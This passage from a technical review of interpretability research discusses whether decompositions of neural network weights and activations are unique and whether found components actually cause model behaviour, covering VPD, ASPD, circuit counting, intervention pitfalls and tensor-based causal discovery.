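A similarity of 0.28 is far above chance but far below the 1 expected if the decomposition were unique. Comparing it with the transcoders' 0.81 exaggerates the difference, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their write vectors and between their read vectors. Even parts that agreed at 0.81 in both would score only about 0.66 as matrices. It is fairer to compare 0.81 with the scores of about 0.5 for VPD's separate vectors. Transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, do slightly worse than VPD. A minority of subcomponents could also recur almost exactly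 in every run despite the low average.

Low agreement could mean that training gets stuck in different imperfect solutions, or that many solutions are equally good. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues suggest that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" instead of one true set, and that neural networks learn well partly because so many settings of the weights work. The copying network gives this view some support, because it has three optimal accounts even without errors in training, but it is unknown whether real language models also have several optimal accounts. The researchers consider agreement between seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness to the model's computation.

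High agreement wouldn't be conclusive either, for the reason Harshman gave about simple structure. The transcoders that scored 0.81 are the same kind that split their features when given more capacity.

### Tying the parts to activations

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) also point out that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), gets that information from the activations.

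ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and pairs each of its features with one subcomponent, which is on only when the feature is active. Training minimises both the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the residual stream and the subcomponents' error in reproducing the output of the weight matrix W. On average, 32 features are active at each token. ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to W or test them at different strengths. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to a transcoder they had recast as a parameter decomposition, the transcoder's parts generally became harder to interpret and edit.

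They compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The table gives the results for the two larger models, with each matrix split into 36,864 subcomponents.

| Test | Gemma: ASPD | Gemma: VPD | Qwen: ASPD | Qwen: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the odd example out (chance is 0.20) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Overlap between the tokens of different parts (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
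| Match in meaning with the feature a part affects most (chance is 0) | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Precision of edits, relative to random edits | 2.7 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

In the first test, a language model is given four texts on which one part is active and one text on which a different part is active, and has to find the odd one out. The last two tests use a separately trained autoencoder, rather than ASPD itself, to evaluate ASPD's features.

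ASPD is clearly ahead, but its edits are less precise than the ratios make them seem. Removing the parts that most affect one feature in Qwen-3-8B was 6.7 times as precise as removing random parts, yet only about 5% of the total change fell on the intended feature. The comparison may also understate how well VPD can do. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues say that the penalty on gates usually needs tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used one setting for all three. They also tried a version that adjusts the penalty automatically, which still did poorly on the larger models. The recast transcoder, which has no separate loss for rebuilding the residual stream, scored 0.60 on the odd-one-out test for Qwen-3-8B, slightly above ASPD, but only 0.29 for Gemma-2-2B. The extra tie to activations therefore seems to help on some matrices more than others.

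In the copying network, the tie makes the parts unique in some cases but not in others. If the autoencoder has two features, the sparsest exact choice is (1,0) and (0,1), because features can only be present in non-negative amounts. The features (1,0) and (1,1), which match the write vectors of account B, would need a negative amount of (1,0) to produce the input (0,1). The gates then follow account A, and with these gates its two subcomponents are the only ones that copy all three inputs correctly, so the activations determine the decomposition in this case.

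With three features, however, the autoencoder can give every input its own feature, which is even sparser. The subcomponent for (1,0) then only has to work on that input, and (1,0) ∘ (1,a) copies it correctly for any number a. The read vectors are therefore no longer determined, and the three subcomponents need not add up to W. VPD's test of different strengths would have ruled this out, because a subcomponent meant for one input would disturb the others.

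The tie therefore favors parts that switch on and off with sparse features. It can make the parts unique only if the features are unique and the gates they supply allow only one solution for the weights. Cao and colleagues' tests show that the resulting parts are easier to interpret and edit, but parts could pass all these tests and still differ between training runs.

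## From a unique component to a cause of behaviour

People usually take a network apart because they want to know why it does something. An explanation based on a tensor decomposition makes three separate claims:

1. The tensor has only one decomposition into components.
2. The components correspond to parts that the network uses.
3. A particular part causes a particular behaviour.

A uniqueness theorem can prove the first claim. The other two are about what the network does with the components, so they need other evidence.

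### A component that the network ignores

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how the first claim can hold while the third fails. The inputs f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of two features, and the hidden neurons compute

h₁ = f₁ and h₂ = f₁ + 2f₂

Feature 1 therefore points along (1, 1) in the space of neurons and feature 2 along (0, 2). Suppose an analyst records the neurons' activations for the inputs (2, 0) and (1, 1), then records them again in a second condition where feature 1 is three times as strong. The activations form the same 2 × 2 × 2 tensor as in "Why matrix factors are ambiguous and what a third mode adds". By Kruskal's theorem, its two components are unique, and each matches one feature.

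The network still needs an output. Here are two possibilities:

| Output | Values in the first condition | Values in the second condition | After deleting component 1 | After deleting component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2, 1 | 6, 3 | Always 0 | No change |
| h₂ − h₁ | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | No change | Always 0 |

The activation tensor is the same in both cases, so no analysis of that tensor alone can show which feature affects the output. A network with both outputs would use both features, which satisfies the second claim, but feature 2 would still have no effect on the first output.

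A different choice of modes avoids part of this problem. In the stacked Jacobians described in "Recovering a network's weights from its function", one mode is the network's output. A hidden unit that no output depends on has a zero vector in that mode, so it doesn't appear as a component.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A *probe*, a simple model trained to read a quantity from the activations, could estimate how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder tasks. Removing the directions the probe used did not lower the transformers' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point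 for a random attention link. Other interventions suggested that the removed directions help compute where attention goes. The network therefore probably uses them, even though it can answer correctly without them.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on a language model's final layer could find the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where the activations for the objects affected the model's answer but probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well, but the activations no longer affected the answer.

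### When an intervention misleads

The obvious test of the third claim is to change a part and see whether the behaviour changes. This test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights. The neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A second neuron, which the model does use, is −1 before a singular verb and 1 before a plural one. The activations are therefore (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". A common test copies the activation along one direction from one input to another. If the analyst copies it along (1, 1) from "the woman" to "the man", the activations for "the man" become (0, 1), and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". Gender seems to control the number of the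 verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

Sutter and colleagues found similar cases in trained models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could change whether the model carried a one in two-digit addition by intervening within a certain plane of the activations. But deleting the plane only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depends on it. They point out that a match between an algorithm and a network can be unique and still spurious in this way.

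Deletion can mislead too, because it misses causes that have a backup. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so it still breaks if one is removed. Similarly, if two neurons can each produce an answer, deleting them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the small drop in accuracy as strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the plane.

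### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can list every explanation that passes the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network they had trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They tried both strategies that researchers normally use.

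The first strategy is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

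The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", with "A or B" and "A and B" as intermediate values. The researchers took two such algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if copying these values from one input to another always had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

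Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The problem also appeared in a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits.

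The weights of all these networks were already known exactly, so a theorem showing that a network's function determines its weights would not reduce the counts. The tensor theorems give a single answer partly because they fix its form in advance, as a sum of a given number of rank-one terms, whereas the tests that Méloux and colleagues used accept any subnetwork and any consistent labels.

Some of the explanations barely differ. For one circuit in a network of the same size, the published list includes 24 sets of labels, two of which differ only in whether they label a single neuron as an OR gate or as a copy of its first input. The neuron's first input is "not both" and its second is "neither". The two labels would give different results only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. The totals therefore probably overstate the ambiguity, but it is real, because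 many of the other explanations place different computations in different parts of the network.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, even though nobody can list all the explanations of a language model. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) then asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary. The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each.

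Each question had two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?". Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba", the answer to the first step, above "Scar".

| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work |
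|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The chosen neurons worked for other phrasings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. The models were small, and the results apply only to subsets of the 12 neurons chosen for each question. Yavuz also judged the non-overlapping subsets by the model's preference between the two answers, without having it write an answer.

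Non-overlapping subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without being separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects may simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1. If the preference starts at 4, any five neurons flip the answer, and many pairs of such groups don't overlap. If it starts at 8, flipping takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. Every neuron has a definite effect in both cases, but in the first case no single group is responsible for the flip.

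The data look much like this. The effect of a subset was roughly the sum of its neurons' separate effects, reduced by about a fifth. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the preference started below 4, and for only 4 of the 13 where it started higher. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.)

A separate experiment shows that neurons can affect an answer without carrying any information about the question. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model's performance depends on these neurons being active, but they don't seem to determine which city it chooses.

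### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is sufficient if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. They also mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different basic entities and make identical predictions.

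Thurstone defended rotated factors in much the same way, and Harshman's reply still seems right. Two explanations that pass the same limited set of tests can still imply different results for interventions that nobody has tried. If they imply the same results for every possible intervention, there may be nothing left to decide.

How much non-uniqueness matters also depends on how people use the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the problems it causes when someone files an explanation as evidence, and argues that findings about circuits do not hold under other, equally defensible methods of analysis. An engineer who only wants to change a model's behaviour, however, may need just one explanation that works.

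Another reply is that the network itself may be redundant, so a method that finds several mechanisms could be correct. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but the connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can do the same job. The low agreement between VPD runs could have a similar cause.

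Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, go further and argue that networks normally have many different mechanisms for the same task. They found two circuits in GPT-2 that could each complete sentences with the right one of two names 100% of the time. Only 4.1% of the connections in the two circuits combined belonged to both. However, removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. If the two circuits worked independently, removing one would not have disabled the other. Either the few shared connections are crucial or the rest of the network interferes. A circuit that can do a task by itself is therefore not necessarily how the full model does it.

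### Interventions as a third mode

There is a setting in which a unique component does describe a cause, because the third mode records interventions. Ouyang, Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery*, study variables that affect each other through linear equations:

x_i = Σ_j Λ_ij x_j + ε_i

Here Λ_ij is the direct effect of x_j on x_i, and ε_i is noise. The effects cannot form loops. The task is to find Λ from the covariances, which measure how the variables vary together.

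A single covariance matrix is not enough. In one model, x₁ causes x₂ through x₂ = 2x₁ + ε₂, and the noise in both variables has variance 1. In another, x₂ causes x₁ through x₁ = 0.4x₂ + ε₁, and the noise variances are 0.2 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Both models have a covariance matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). The inverse of this matrix, called the *precision matrix*, shows where the ambiguity comes from:

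```
[  5 -2 ]
[ -2  1 ]

= (1,0) ∘ (1,0)  +  (-2,1) ∘ (-2,1)               x1 causes x2

= 5 (1,-0.4) ∘ (1,-0.4)  +  0.2 (0,1) ∘ (0,1)     x2 causes x1
```

Each term represents one variable's equation. For example, (−2, 1) represents −2x₁ + x₂ = ε₂. The two models are therefore two factorisations of the same matrix.

When an experimenter sets x₂ at random, x₂ no longer depends on its original causes. This replaces the equation for x₂ but doesn't change the equation for x₁. Ouyang and colleagues show how to calculate the replacement's contribution and subtract it, leaving only the term for x₁. That term distinguishes the two models, because it is (1,0) ∘ (1,0) if x₁ causes x₂ and 5 (1,−0.4) ∘ (1,−0.4) if x₂ causes x₁.

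With more variables and experiments, stacking the matrices gives a tensor with the CP decomposition

T = Σ_i ω_i v_i ∘ v_i ∘ b_i

The vector v_i contains the coefficients of the equation for x_i, and ω_i is one divided by the variance of the noise in that equation. The entries of b_i are 0 for experiments that intervene on x_i and 1 for the others. The vectors v_i are always linearly independent, so by Kruskal's theorem the decomposition is unique if every variable has a different pattern of interventions. Each component then gives the direct causes of one variable and the sizes of their effects.

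Few experiments are needed, because m experiments allow 2^m different patterns. A set of 400 variables needs nine experiments and a set of 3,072 needs twelve, plus one dataset without interventions in each case. However, each experiment has to intervene on many variables at once.

In practice, the patterns are often nearly parallel, which makes the full decomposition sensitive to noise. Ouyang and colleagues therefore use the tensor to find a variable without causes, remove it, and repeat. In simulations with up to 400 variables, the method's score for finding the right causal links stayed above 0.94 out of 1. On a physical device with lamps and light sensors, it found only half of the links. A nonlinear version, which uses neural networks instead of a tensor, found all of them but also some false ones.

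### Which assumptions a network could meet

| Assumption | Inside a neural network |
|---|---|
| No loops | True within a single pass through the network |
| Known interventions that cut a variable off from its causes | Possible, because the analyst can overwrite any neuron |
| Separate, uncorrelated noise in every variable | False unless the analyst adds noise |
| Linear equations | Approximately true for small changes |
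| Known variables | True for neurons but not for features |

Interventions are much easier in a network than in a cell or an economy, but the method also requires a neuron's equation to have a noise term with non-zero variance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network has no randomness of its own, so the input determines every activation. A neuron's equation therefore has no noise term. Setting a neuron to zero, a common intervention, doesn't work either, because a fixed value has no variance. The analyst would have to overwrite the neuron with random values.

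An analyst could avoid the problems of noise and nonlinearity by keeping the prompt fixed and adding a little independent noise to every neuron, because a network with smooth activation functions responds almost linearly to such small changes. But Λ would then contain the derivatives of each neuron with respect to earlier ones, which the analyst can compute directly from the weights. The analyst would also already know the causal order. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons reveals links to all the neurons downstream, which just reproduces the network's architecture.

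The method would be more useful for features, whose effects on one another are unknown, but features are not known variables. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) deals with hidden variables observed only through a fixed linear mixture. It requires at least as many measurements as hidden variables, which rules out superposition. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) sets up the problem without that limit.

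Both assume that each experiment intervenes on a single hidden variable. This is hard to do in a network before the features are known. Changing a word in the prompt probably changes many features at once, and overwriting a neuron affects every feature whose direction involves that neuron.
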